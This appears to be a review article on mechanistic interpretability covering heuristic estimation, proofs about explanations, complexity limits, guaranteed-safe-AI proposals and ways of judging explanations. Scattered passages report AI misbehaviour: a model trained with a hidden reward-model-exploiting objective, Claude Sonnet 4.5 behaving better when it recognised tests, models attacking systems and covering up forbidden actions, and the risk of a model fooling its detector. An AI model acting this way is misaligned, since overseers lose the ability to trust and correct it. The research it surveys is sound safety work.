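$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$

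The context is there to prevent cheating. If there were only one average to estimate, the explanation could simply state it.

The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term that the center has not formally defined. Loosely, it must deduce its answer from the network's structure rather than generalise from examples. Suppose the structure of a network with $n$-bit inputs suggests that its average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs that the estimator tries. Sampling would give an estimate close to 1. A mechanistic estimator should answer $100/2^n$, because nothing in the structure suggests that the other inputs behave like those 100.

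Neyman uses an example to show how such a cautious method could keep up with sampling. A circuit with 100 input bits has an average output of 0.49, but a simple analysis estimates 0.5. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. A gap too large to be chance must have a cause, which an explanation can identify. Different parts of the circuit might reuse the same inputs, making those parts correlated, or only ten of the bits might matter, in which case the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations.

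The center's main conjecture, still unproved, is that every such gap has a cause that can be described briefly. Even if a short explanation exists, it might be impossible to find, so a stronger version of the conjecture says that a second algorithm can build the explanation while the network trains, using an amount of computation comparable to that of training.

### Beating sampling on untrained networks

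In May 2026, the center published its first full result for neural networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output from its weights, without running the network. The networks they study have only MLP layers, with random weights and inputs drawn from a normal distribution.

Their method tracks cumulants, numbers that summarise a distribution. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order ones are variances and covariances. Higher orders measure departures from a bell curve, for which they are all zero. The method has four steps:

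1. Write down the cumulants of the input, up to a chosen order $K$.
2. At each weight matrix, calculate the new cumulants from the old ones.
3. At each nonlinear function, approximate the function by a series of polynomials and use it to estimate the cumulants of the result.
4. Repeat to the last layer, and report the estimated mean.

A tiny case shows where the error comes from. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the network compute

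$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2), \qquad \text{output} = \mathrm{ReLU}(z).$$

Each of the two neurons has mean 0.40 and variance 0.34, so $z$ has mean 0 and variance 0.68. If $z$ followed a bell curve, the average output would be $0.40 \times \sqrt{0.68}$, or about 0.33. The true average is 0.28, because $z$ is exactly 0 a quarter of the time, which would not happen if it followed a bell curve. Higher-order cumulants can correct for this error. In a wide random network, $z$ would be the sum of hundreds of such terms and much closer to a bell curve, so the method becomes more accurate with width.

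Wu, Lecomte and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently wide networks of fixed depth, the method reaches a mean squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$ in time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, where $n$ is the width. Sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions and $\varepsilon^2$ at most of order $1/n^2$. The error is averaged over random weights, so the theorem does not bound the error for any one network.

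In tests on ReLU networks of width 256, the best versions of the method were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling when the networks had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient when they had four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling at the highest order tested. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the method often takes longer to run than sampling because the researchers have not optimised their code.

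### Failures too rare to sample

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues tested the method on rare events by estimating how often an output passes a high threshold. They allowed the method about as much computation as 5,695 random runs. Its typical error was under 30% even for events with a probability of about one in 570,000, which that many runs would have only about a 1% chance of producing. It remained better than the alternatives, including always guessing zero, down to events nearly 100 times rarer still.

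Suppose a model fails on one input in 570,000. Someone who tests it on 5,695 random inputs has a 99% chance of seeing no failure. They could then say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about one in 1,900, which is 300 times the true rate. An estimate from the weights could be much closer to the true rate if its assumptions hold.

A compact proof would need to establish an accuracy of 99.9998% to be informative about such a failure, and the best low-compute proof for Max-of-K reaches 95.3%. However, the model cannot fail on the inputs the proof covers. The proof also identifies those inputs, so a researcher could run the Max-of-K model on the remaining 790,000 or so and know its accuracy exactly. For a language model, even a small fraction of the inputs would be far too many to run.

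The estimate gives no such protection for particular inputs, because it concerns an average over a stated distribution. The Alignment Research Center hopes to address this through training, in which one process would search for input distributions with a high estimated rate of catastrophe and another would adjust the model to lower that rate. The center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* therefore says that the estimator must be robust to adversaries. The May 2026 tests used random networks, whose weights nobody had chosen to mislead the method.

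Training is the largest gap, because it can make specific high-order cumulants important, and a method that tracks only the lowest orders will miss them. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the random case to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be an algorithm that updates some "advice" about which cumulants to track after each training step. One proposal is to describe the trained weights as a random draw from a more structured distribution, but the center doesn't think this works quite as stated. In 2025, it reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the final weights are trained.

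Applying the method to a language model raises further difficulties, because the method does not yet handle attention layers and nobody can write down the distribution of the model's input texts as a formula. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on the center's earlier work, reports that methods that use a model's internals can estimate the probability of rare outputs better than naive sampling, but the team has since turned to simpler networks to develop the theory.

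Calculating the probability of failure also requires a precise definition of failure. For Max-of-K, failure is any answer other than the largest number. For a language model, the center imagines a detector, built from other AI models, that examines each output for signs of catastrophe. A model more capable than its detector could learn to fool it, and even a perfect estimate would then give only the rate of failures that the detector recognises.

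## What a proof about an explanation leaves open

Suppose verifiers improve until they can handle a whole language model. A developer has an explanation of why the model refuses to help people make weapons: one feature detects such requests, and a circuit turns that feature's activity into a refusal. A verifier proves that the circuit's outputs stay within a tolerance of the model's on every prompt in a stated set. The developer concludes that the model will not help anyone make a weapon. Besides the proof, this conclusion needs four premises:

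1. Every input the model receives in use belongs to the stated set.
2. The formal property, here a high logit for a token that begins a refusal, captures what the developer wants.
3. The explanation includes everything that affects whether the model helps.
4. The feature responds to weapon requests, as its label claims.

### A counterexample to each premise

Suppose the set contains every English prompt of up to 1,000 tokens. A prompt in Welsh is outside it, and so is a long web page that the model fetches with a search tool. A developer could enforce the first premise by rejecting every input outside the set, but the product would not accept prompts in Welsh. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes a model from the system around it, which may include tools, other models and a method for choosing tokens. An explanation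 of the model alone may not account for what the system does.

The formal property can hold while the model does harm. For example, a reply can begin with "I can't help with that" and then give the harmful instructions. Banning a list of chemical names would not fix this, because the model could use nicknames. A model that refuses every request would satisfy both properties but be useless.

An explanation can fall within the proof's tolerance and still be missing a part. Suppose each logit in the circuit may differ from the model's by up to 2. If "refuse" leads "comply" by 1 in the circuit, its lead in the model could be anything from −3 to 5, so the model may comply even though the proof is correct. The proof guarantees that the model makes the same choice as the circuit only when the circuit's lead is more than twice the tolerance. Even if their outputs were identical, the circuit and the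 model could work in different ways. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which concerns outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which also requires the intermediate steps to match.

The proof refers to the feature only by number, so it would remain valid whatever the feature was called and cannot show that the label is correct. Suppose the feature labelled "weapon request" really detects chemistry vocabulary. Given a request for plans for a 3D-printed gun, the feature stays inactive and the circuit and the model both comply, so they still agree, as the proof requires.

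A developer can avoid the last two premises by proving the desired property about the model itself and using the explanation only as a guide to the proof, as Gross and colleagues did for Max-of-K. The developer would still need the right inputs, the right property and enough computing power to find the proof.

### How hard the computation is

Computer scientists usually measure the difficulty of such problems against 3-SAT. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$", and the task is to find values of 0 or 1 for the variables that make every clause true. Checking a proposed solution is quick, which puts 3-SAT in the class NP. 3-SAT is also NP-complete, so a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. The class P contains the problems that can be solved in time that grows no faster than a power of their size. Most researchers believe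 P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A small construction shows why it is at least as hard as 3-SAT. Give the network one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, and turn the clause above into

$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(c - a - b),$$

which is 0 if $a = b = 0$ and $c = 1$, and 1 for every other choice of zeros and ones. To rule out values in between, subtract $x - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$ for each input $x$. This penalty is zero only when $x$ is 0 or 1. If there are $m$ clauses, the sum of all these terms reaches $m$ only at a solution. Proving that the output always stays below $m$ is therefore the same as proving that the puzzle has no solution. If P and NP differ, no verifier can be sound, complete and fast on every ReLU network.

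Finding explanations is hard too. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied searches for circuits of neurons in networks made only of MLP layers. Finding a circuit under a size limit that gives the network's output on one input, with all other neurons removed, is NP-complete. Requiring the circuit to match on all possible inputs moves the problem into $\Sigma_2^p$, a class believed to be harder, because one run is enough to check a proposed circuit on one input, but checking it on every input is itself a verification problem.

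The search is still hard when restricted to shallow networks or small circuits. Approximating the smallest circuit is also hard in all five senses that Adolfi and colleagues considered. Transformers contain MLPs, so these results are also relevant to neuron-level searches in language models.

A fast algorithm can meet some weaker requests, such as finding a quasi-minimal circuit (one with at least one essential neuron) for a single input. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular searches, which remove one component at a time, succeed at this easier task. That would explain why the circuits these searches find often contain superfluous parts and fail on new inputs.

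### What the October 2026 refutation changed

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP. It held that, for some constant $c > 0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT with $n$ variables needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted it with an algorithm that takes about

$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps, an exponent that grows slightly more slowly than $n$. An internal Claude model found another refutation, which Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents.

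| Result | Assumption it needs | Status after the refutation |
|---|---|---|
| No complete verifier is fast on every ReLU network | P ≠ NP | Keeps its support |
| No search always finds a circuit within a size limit quickly | P ≠ NP | Keeps its support |
| Searches for circuits that match on all inputs cannot be efficiently rewritten as 3-SAT problems | NP ≠ $\Sigma_2^p$ | Keeps its support |
| No search has a cost that explodes only with depth or circuit size | FPT ≠ W[1], a conjecture about problems with a small parameter | Not refuted, but ETH was an argument for it |
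| Complete verification takes time exponential in the number of inputs | ETH | Loses its support |

A claim that loses its support may still be true, as Lance Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. The new algorithm also doesn't speed up every problem in NP. Translating the travelling salesman problem into 3-SAT, for example, adds so many variables that the gain disappears. The same may well happen with verification problems, because encoding a network's arithmetic takes many variables.

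The refutation will not make any existing verifier faster. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to trying every possibility unless the input has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

P versus NP is still open. Bill Gasarch's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives two reasons for believing that the classes differ. Many people have failed to find a fast algorithm for an NP-complete problem, and finding one would make every problem in NP easy. The first reason now looks weaker, since long failure was also a reason to believe ETH, but the second never applied to ETH. Gasarch suggests replacing ETH with the conjecture that 3-SAT needs more than $2^{n^c}$ steps for some $c$ between 0 and 1. If $c$ were a half, a problem with 10,000 variables would need on the order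 of $2^{100}$ steps, which is still too many to run.

### Why particular networks may be easier

Worst-case hardness means that no method is fast on every network. The hard networks in these proofs encode puzzles, and ordinary training may never produce anything like them. 3-SAT solvers often work well on large problems that arise in practice, and Adolfi and colleagues propose using them for the circuit problems that are NP-complete. Hardness results also describe how the required computation grows with network size, so they don't show that any particular network is infeasible to analyse. Hadad and colleagues found circuits with proven guarantees in small image networks.

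Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes good circuits easier to find, but they think the evidence so far is against it, because current searches often return poor circuits. That evidence is indirect, since a crude search can fail on an easy problem. Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, and the hardness results do not rule this out.

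### When a simple explanation must be wrong

Even with unlimited computing power, a short explanation may be unable to match a model exactly. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity $K(f)$ of a function $f$ is the length of the shortest program that computes it. If $f$ is the model and $g$ is an explanation that predicts the model's outputs, then

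$$K(g) < K(f) \;\Rightarrow\; g(x) \ne f(x)\ \text{for at least one input } x.$$

The proof is that if $g$ and $f$ agreed on every input, the shortest program for $g$ would also compute $f$, so $K(f)$ could not be larger than $K(g)$.

The argument is correct, but it proves less than it may seem to. It compares the length of the explanation with the length of the shortest program that reproduces the model's behaviour, not with the number of parameters, so a huge network that computes a simple function can have a short and perfect explanation. It also guarantees only that a shorter explanation is wrong on at least one input, without showing which input or how large the error is.

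Whether such errors matter depends on the explanation's purpose. "It outputs the largest number" is a good short explanation of a Max-of-4 model, but an exact explanation would also have to reproduce the model's mistakes. For a model with 99.92% accuracy, the short explanation is wrong on roughly 13,000 of the 16.8 million inputs. You can ignore these errors if you only want to know how the model usually works, but not if you want to know when it fails. If a secret password makes a model misbehave, an explanation that omits the password is shorter and almost always right, but it doesn't help defend against an attacker who knows the password.

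Rao also argues that a simpler explanation must have some average error under any distribution of inputs, but the average error is zero if the explanation differs from the model only on inputs that never occur. A short explanation can therefore be exactly right over a stated set of inputs, or right everywhere to within a tolerance. Verifiers prove claims of both kinds.

For some functions, no short explanation is even approximately accurate. If someone fills in a very long table of yes-or-no answers by tossing a coin, it is almost certain that every program less than a sixth as long as the table gets at least a quarter of the answers wrong. Rao states this for programs nearly as long as the table, but the counting argument in the proof supports it only for programs up to about 18% of the table's length.

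### Explanatory optimism

Unlike a random table, a trained network can generalise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that it does so by using regularities in its training data, and that these regularities make a shorter description possible. But they point out that a compressed file is shorter than the original without being easier to understand. Interpretability therefore needs a further assumption, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form holds that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligent system of a suitable class, and its weak form holds that they can understand most of it.

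Ayonrinde and Jaburi present the principle as a conjecture and offer no argument that it is true. They have not yet defined the class of systems it covers or what would count as "most". An analogy with computers counts in its favour. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory, and perhaps a person with enough time, notes and good explanations can likewise understand any other intelligence. Researchers have also worked out the algorithms inside some small networks, such as the one for modular addition.

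The analogy is weak because a patient person could carry out every multiplication in a language model by hand and still not understand why it gave its answer. The main threat to the principle is what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which a model relies on but nobody can translate into human terms. Even without alien concepts, a model could be hard to understand if its behaviour came from millions of small rules that are each easy to grasp. Lee and colleagues' program for ranking numbers was a small example of this.

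The weak form might be enough to correct common mistakes, but it would not be enough for a worst-case guarantee that relies on human understanding, because the part nobody understands could include rare harmful behaviour. The answer also depends on the precision required. Ayonrinde and Jaburi endorse the view that one can interpret a network only at a chosen level of precision. People may be able to understand a model roughly but not in detail.

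### Proving that an AI system is safe

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a kind of proof that does not depend on people understanding the network. It has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a limit on probability, such as

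$$\Pr_{W}[\text{the system's actions violate } S] \le \varepsilon,$$

where $W$ is the world model and $S$ the specification. This makes explicit two things that the developer in the weapons example left unstated: what counts as harm, and how a model's output leads to it.

Critics doubt that anyone can write down either one well enough. Andrew Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a proof applies to a mathematical model, never directly to the physical world. For example, to prove that a DNA sequence ordered from a synthesis machine will not harm anyone, a verifier would need a model of what the product does in a human body, and biologists have nothing close to one. Even if the model's laws were perfect, the verifier would need accurate data about the starting conditions.

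One reply is that a world model can be cautious instead of exact. To prove that a robot arm never hits anyone, engineers don't need to predict where people will walk. If nobody nearby can move faster than 2 metres per second and the arm always stops within half a second, a person can move at most a metre while it brakes. The arm therefore only has to start braking while everyone is still more than a metre beyond the furthest point it can reach before it stops. The proof then covers every path a person could take. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow for uncertainty in the world model, and for monitoring that switches to a safer backup system if events contradict the model.

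The less is known about what is harmful, the more a cautious system has to reject. A cautious DNA machine might have to reject every sequence that is not on an approved list. That rule could be acceptable, but the safety would come from the people who approved the list, and the proof would show only that the machine follows it.

Defenders can also narrow the specification from "no harm" to the absence of a particular event, such as a collision or a power cut. This works best for systems with a limited range of physical actions. A general-purpose language model acts mostly through people who read its answers, so a proof that it causes no harm would need cautious assumptions about what readers might do. Almost no answer is provably safe if readers might do anything, but a proof that assumes limits on their behaviour depends on a claim that no verifier can check.

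## Comparing tested and proved explanations

A proof about an explanation rests on premises that only testing can support, and a tested explanation may fail on inputs nobody tried. The table gives the main figures for each kind of explanation to help developers choose between them.

| Explanation | Scope | Error | Main assumption | Largest model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | One prompt, or prompts from a template | 0.46 of a logit gap of 3.56 (GPT-2 small) | Disabling the rest of the model doesn't change what the circuit does | Claude 3.5 Haiku, one prompt at a time | At least one run per connection in a simple search |
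| Sentences from a natural language autoencoder (NLA) | One activation | 20% to 40% of variance unexplained | A description that rebuilds the activation is true | Claude Opus 4.6 | A day and a half on 16 GPUs to train (Gemma 3 27B) |
| Program | One attention head's weights on sample stories | 61% overlap (GPT-2 small) | The stories are typical | Llama 3B | About $150 for 1,664 heads |
| Proved circuit | Every input in small regions around three images | Never above a set tolerance | The regions contain the inputs that matter | Image network with 72 filters | 50 minutes per circuit |
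| Proved replacement layer | Every activation in a box at one layer | Median bound of about 50 (GPT-2, layer 6, after retraining) | The box contains the paraphrases that matter | Gemma 2 2B | Typically under 90 seconds per sentence and layer |
| Compact proof | All 16.8 million inputs | 95.3% accuracy proved, 99.92% true | None beyond the stated inputs | One-layer transformer | 34 million operations |
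| Heuristic estimate | Average over a stated distribution | Typically under 30%, for events as rare as one in 570,000 | Untracked correlations are negligible | Random MLPs of width 256 | About as much as 5,695 runs |

The error column mixes logits, variance, overlap and accuracy, so we can't use it to rank the rows. The explanations of commercial models cover single prompts or activations, and the only proofs about a whole model's accuracy are for tiny transformers.

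### Four candidate measures

One attention head in Gemma 7B attends to the marker at the start of the text, except just after an apostrophe, when it attends to the apostrophe. A researcher could explain this head with that sentence, a circuit that detects apostrophes, a program, or a theorem that bounds its attention weights.

One way to compare these explanations is to replace the head with each one and measure how much worse the model performs. This suits programs and circuits. If the explanation is a sentence, another model must first turn it into numbers, so the score partly measures that model's skill. False explanations can also score well. For example, the NLA that started from false descriptions rebuilt activations almost as well as its control.

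Prediction on unseen inputs is a more general test, because all four kinds of explanation can be used to make predictions. A theorem predicts perfectly within the set of inputs it covers but doesn't help outside it. As with models' explanations of themselves, a false explanation can score as well as a true one. The choice of inputs can also decide the result. On a text of 100 tokens with two apostrophes, the explanation "it always attends to the start marker" is right for 98 tokens and wrong only at the apostrophes.

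Description length penalises both errors and complexity. The principle of minimum description length prefers the explanation $E$ that minimises

$$L(E) + L(\text{data} \mid E),$$

where the first term is the length of the explanation in bits and the second is the length of the corrections it needs. Suppose the short rule about the start marker takes 10 bits, and the full rule about apostrophes takes 60 and is always right. For each text of 100 tokens, correcting the short rule takes about 12 bits to identify the two exceptions and 13 or 14 to state where the head attends instead, or 26 in all. For one text, the short rule is cheaper, at 36 bits. For two texts it costs 62 bits, and for a thousand it costs about 26,000, while the full rule still costs 60. Simply listing where every token attends needs no corrections but takes about 525 bits per text.

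The remaining candidate measure is the length of a proof together with the tightness of its bound. It is the hardest measure to cheat, because a false explanation can't push the bound above the true value. But because it gives two numbers, it often can't rank one explanation above another. For Max-of-K, checking triples proved a higher accuracy than checking pairs but took about 16 times as many operations, so neither is better on both measures. Nobody can currently get an informative bound for a language model, so this measure can't yet rank explanations of one.

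### Compositional interpretability

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) builds a general standard from description length. It separates a model's wiring diagram from the functions its boxes compute. An explanation has to cover each box, and the wiring must then account for the behaviour of the whole model.

Let $F(b)$ be the function that box $b$ computes. A researcher can label the box itself, which gives $I_S(b)$, or describe what its function does, which gives $I_C(F(b))$. The framework requires the two to agree:

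$$I_S(b) = I_C(F(b)).$$

A description of behaviour alone doesn't explain how the model produces it. A label alone may be wrong.

Agreement isn't enough, because "it computes a mathematical function" is true of every box. Gauderis and colleagues therefore also require that someone could rebuild each function from its explanation. If $R$ is the rebuilding step and $d$ measures the difference between two functions, then every box must satisfy

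$$d\big(F(b),\ R(I_S(b))\big) \le \varepsilon.$$

Among the explanations that meet this condition, the best is the one with the shortest total description:

$$L = L(\text{wiring}) + \sum_b L(F(b)) + L(I_C).$$

The first two terms depend only on the model. The last is the effort needed to express the functions in concepts a person understands, so it varies from person to person.

For the apostrophe head, the winner depends on $\varepsilon$ and $d$. If a rule may be wrong on 5% of tokens in ordinary text, the short rule qualifies and wins because it is shorter. At 1%, only the full rule qualifies. If $d$ includes only the tokens just after an apostrophe, the short rule is wrong every time. Researchers choose $\varepsilon$ and $d$ themselves, but two people who make the same choices should get the same ranking.

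Researchers can also redraw the diagram, provided that the model's overall function stays the same. Gauderis and colleagues describe a model that classifies animals and their colours. The two mechanisms look entangled in the original wiring, and a better diagram separates them. Redrawing is worthwhile only if it removes at least as many bits from the description of the wiring and functions as it adds to their translation into human terms. Existing methods differ in how much they redraw. Studying neurons keeps the original wiring, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) substitutes new pieces into it, and OpenAI's weight-sparse training disregards it.

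The paper's main guarantee is that compressing a model's diagram always gives a more concise explanation. This holds only if a shorter diagram is never harder to put into human terms, which is close to assuming the conclusion. The step from parts to whole is also exact only when $\varepsilon$ is zero. Otherwise, small errors in the boxes can add up.

### Explanatory virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi begin with two research groups that analysed the same network and published seemingly valid but contradictory explanations. To choose between such explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect the properties that philosophers of science regard as signs of truth. The table applies the main properties to the two rules for the apostrophe head.

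| Virtue | Meaning | "Always the start marker" | The full rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Probability of the data already seen, given the explanation | Wrong on 2 tokens in 100 | Right |
| Fruitfulness | The same for data not available when someone wrote the explanation | Worse on dialogue full of contractions | Still right |
| Conciseness | Description length | 10 bits | 60 bits |
| Falsifiability | Makes testable predictions | Yes | Yes |
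| Co-explanation | Predicts several observations together better than one at a time | No | No |
| Lawfulness | Appeals to general laws about networks | No | No |
| Hard to vary | No small edit improves accuracy minus complexity | No | Yes |

The last row has a precise definition. An explanation is hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of

$$\log \mathrm{Acc}(E) - k(E),$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}$ is accuracy and $k$ is a measure of complexity. If $k$ is description length and the logarithm is in base 2, this is the total description length with its sign reversed. For $n$ texts, the short rule scores $-26n - 10$ and the full rule scores $-60$, so from the second text onwards, adding the clause about apostrophes improves the short rule. Adding "except in poems" to the full rule would only lengthen it. On this criterion the two frameworks agree, which is less surprising given that Ayonrinde is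 an author of both.

However, neither rule yet counts as a mechanistic explanation by Ayonrinde and Jaburi's own definition, which requires a valid explanation to trace a continuous chain from cause to effect. Neither rule describes how the head detects an apostrophe, but a description of the circuit would.

Whole methods meet some of the framework's criteria better than others. SAEs do well on accuracy and simplicity but may be easy to vary. Some of their features barely affect the model's output, so a researcher can change them freely, and researchers often enlarge the dictionary without a clear reason. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that judging SAEs by description length instead of the number of active features avoids unwanted feature splitting and gives a principled way to choose the dictionary size. Circuits are accurate and falsifiable, but researchers mostly study them one at a time,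 and no general law predicts which circuits a network will contain. Induction heads are a partial exception because models reuse them in many tasks.

Compact proofs get the best marks because they measure accuracy and simplicity directly. But the marks are the two researchers' own judgements, and one of them, Jaburi, helped to develop compact proofs. The framework has no rule for weighing one virtue against another, so it is more useful for finding what an explanation lacks than for deciding whether a theorem explains better than a sentence.

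### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can avoid some of these judgements by testing methods on models or activations whose structure they already know. A trained decompiler usually recovered an equivalent program from models compiled from programs. Most of the SAEs tested on artificial activations found few of the true features.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues released in 2025, compares methods on four tasks and five models. Only one of these models has a known circuit. For the others, the benchmark measures how much of the model's performance a circuit keeps as the circuit grows from a few connections to the whole model. If $f(C_k)$ is the share that survives in a circuit with a fraction $k$ of the connections, the error is

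$$\int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

A method that finds the important connections early therefore scores better than one that needs most of the model. The best methods either estimated effects from gradients or learned which connections to keep. A second part of the benchmark tests whether methods can find a known variable in an activation. Distributed alignment search, which learns from labelled examples, did best. SAE features did no better than the raw entries of the activation.

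These tests are limited because a method could do well on compiled models by exploiting their tidy structure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also note that existing benchmarks are specific to one kind of method or to artificial tasks, so they can't be used to compare an explanation in the form of a circuit with one written as a sentence.

Testing an explanation on different inputs is a harder test, and it doesn't require knowing the true mechanism. Many of the pronoun circuits failed this test, the circuit for nested lists passed, and SAE probes for harmful intent did worse than ordinary linear probes. These results come from different tasks and models, so they can't show which kind of explanation carries over best to new inputs, but they do show that a good score on the original inputs is weak evidence that an explanation will carry over.

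### Auditors and readers

An auditing game tests whether explanations help one team find a flaw that another team planted. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit the flaws of reward models, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only prompt the model, failed.

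Auditors with access to the weights also had access to the training data, so this game doesn't show how much interpretability contributed. The later version with AI auditors separated the two, and an NLA helped only the auditors that could not search the training data. Developers usually have their own training data, so they can use the simple baseline of searching it, although they need some idea of what to look for.

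Fewer studies have tested human readers. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Hase and Bansal gave people explanations of simple classifiers and measured whether the explanations helped them predict the classifiers' outputs. Only two of the five methods clearly helped, each in a particular setting. People's ratings of an explanation did not predict how much it had helped them.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats usefulness as a separate quality from faithfulness and plausibility, and concludes that no single measure is enough for every task. A fact-checker, for example, needs to know when to distrust a verdict, and a readable, persuasive explanation can make that harder. Researchers have rarely tested whether circuits and proofs help people with such tasks, and the people who read them are mostly the researchers who made them.

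### What interpretability should aim for

Researchers also disagree about which of these tests should count, because they disagree about the field's purpose. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) proposes working on "proxy tasks", measurable problems chosen because success on them would be evidence of progress towards safe AI. It recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and inventing new ones only when those fail.

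Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that its rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a vector for that recognition from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of about 8%. This method required neither a circuit nor a dictionary of features. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) pointed out that simple steering had worked better here than more complex methods.

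The team's other evidence comes from its own work on SAEs, which took up much of 2024. The team improved the SAEs' reconstruction scores but could not tell how much a smaller error mattered. Nanda, Engels and colleagues think they learned far more from testing SAEs on practical tasks, where the results were mostly disappointing. They don't rule out that full reverse-engineering could work with more time. In an interview earlier that year, Nanda had been more doubtful about guarantees and saw no realistic way to understand enough of a model to provide robust ones. The interviewer, Wiblin, summarises the alternative as picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and filling the gaps with other techniques.

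One commenter on the announcement objected that judging research by its expected impact discourages breakthroughs, because nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's work. Another replied that most progress is incremental. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues more specifically that interpretability takes a lot of resources, and that if it must always outperform less demanding methods that ignore a model's internals, researchers will keep the work that passes this test rather than the work that increases understanding. That is a real risk for young methods. But a method that repeatedly performs worse than a linear probe needs other evidence that it produces understanding, and such evidence has been hard to find for SAEs.

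A year later, Anthropic's team made a similar change. The team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading its written reasoning may catch less. Another is that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what the models were representing when they did so. The team still plans basic research, including work that describes models at other levels of detail.

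Goodfire has taken the opposite approach. Its strongest evidence may come from an image model rather than a language model. When Cammarata first studied the last layer of InceptionV1, almost none of its neurons were interpretable. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of them were easy to interpret, and the model stayed broadly readable across a 300-fold range of sizes. For language models, the best evidence is that descriptions of neurons are good enough to simulate the neurons and repair most of the repairable damage from removing them.

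Others are unconvinced. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, cites Chris Potts of Stanford University, who considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job doesn't necessarily contradict Hilton, because naming what each neuron does doesn't explain how millions of them combine. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) adds that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether Goodfire's methods work on those labs' unpublished architectures, though at least some of the methods probably would.

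Hilton's centre doesn't settle for partial understanding because a proxy task can't reward a method for finding failures that never occur during the test. The centre's estimates for random networks already cover events too rare to sample. Researchers who work on worst-case proofs can cite image networks in which proved circuits held over regions where most tested circuits failed. No one has yet extended either result to a whole trained language model. DeepMind and Anthropic can point to uses of their methods on models that people already rely on, but those uses don't bound what the models will do next.
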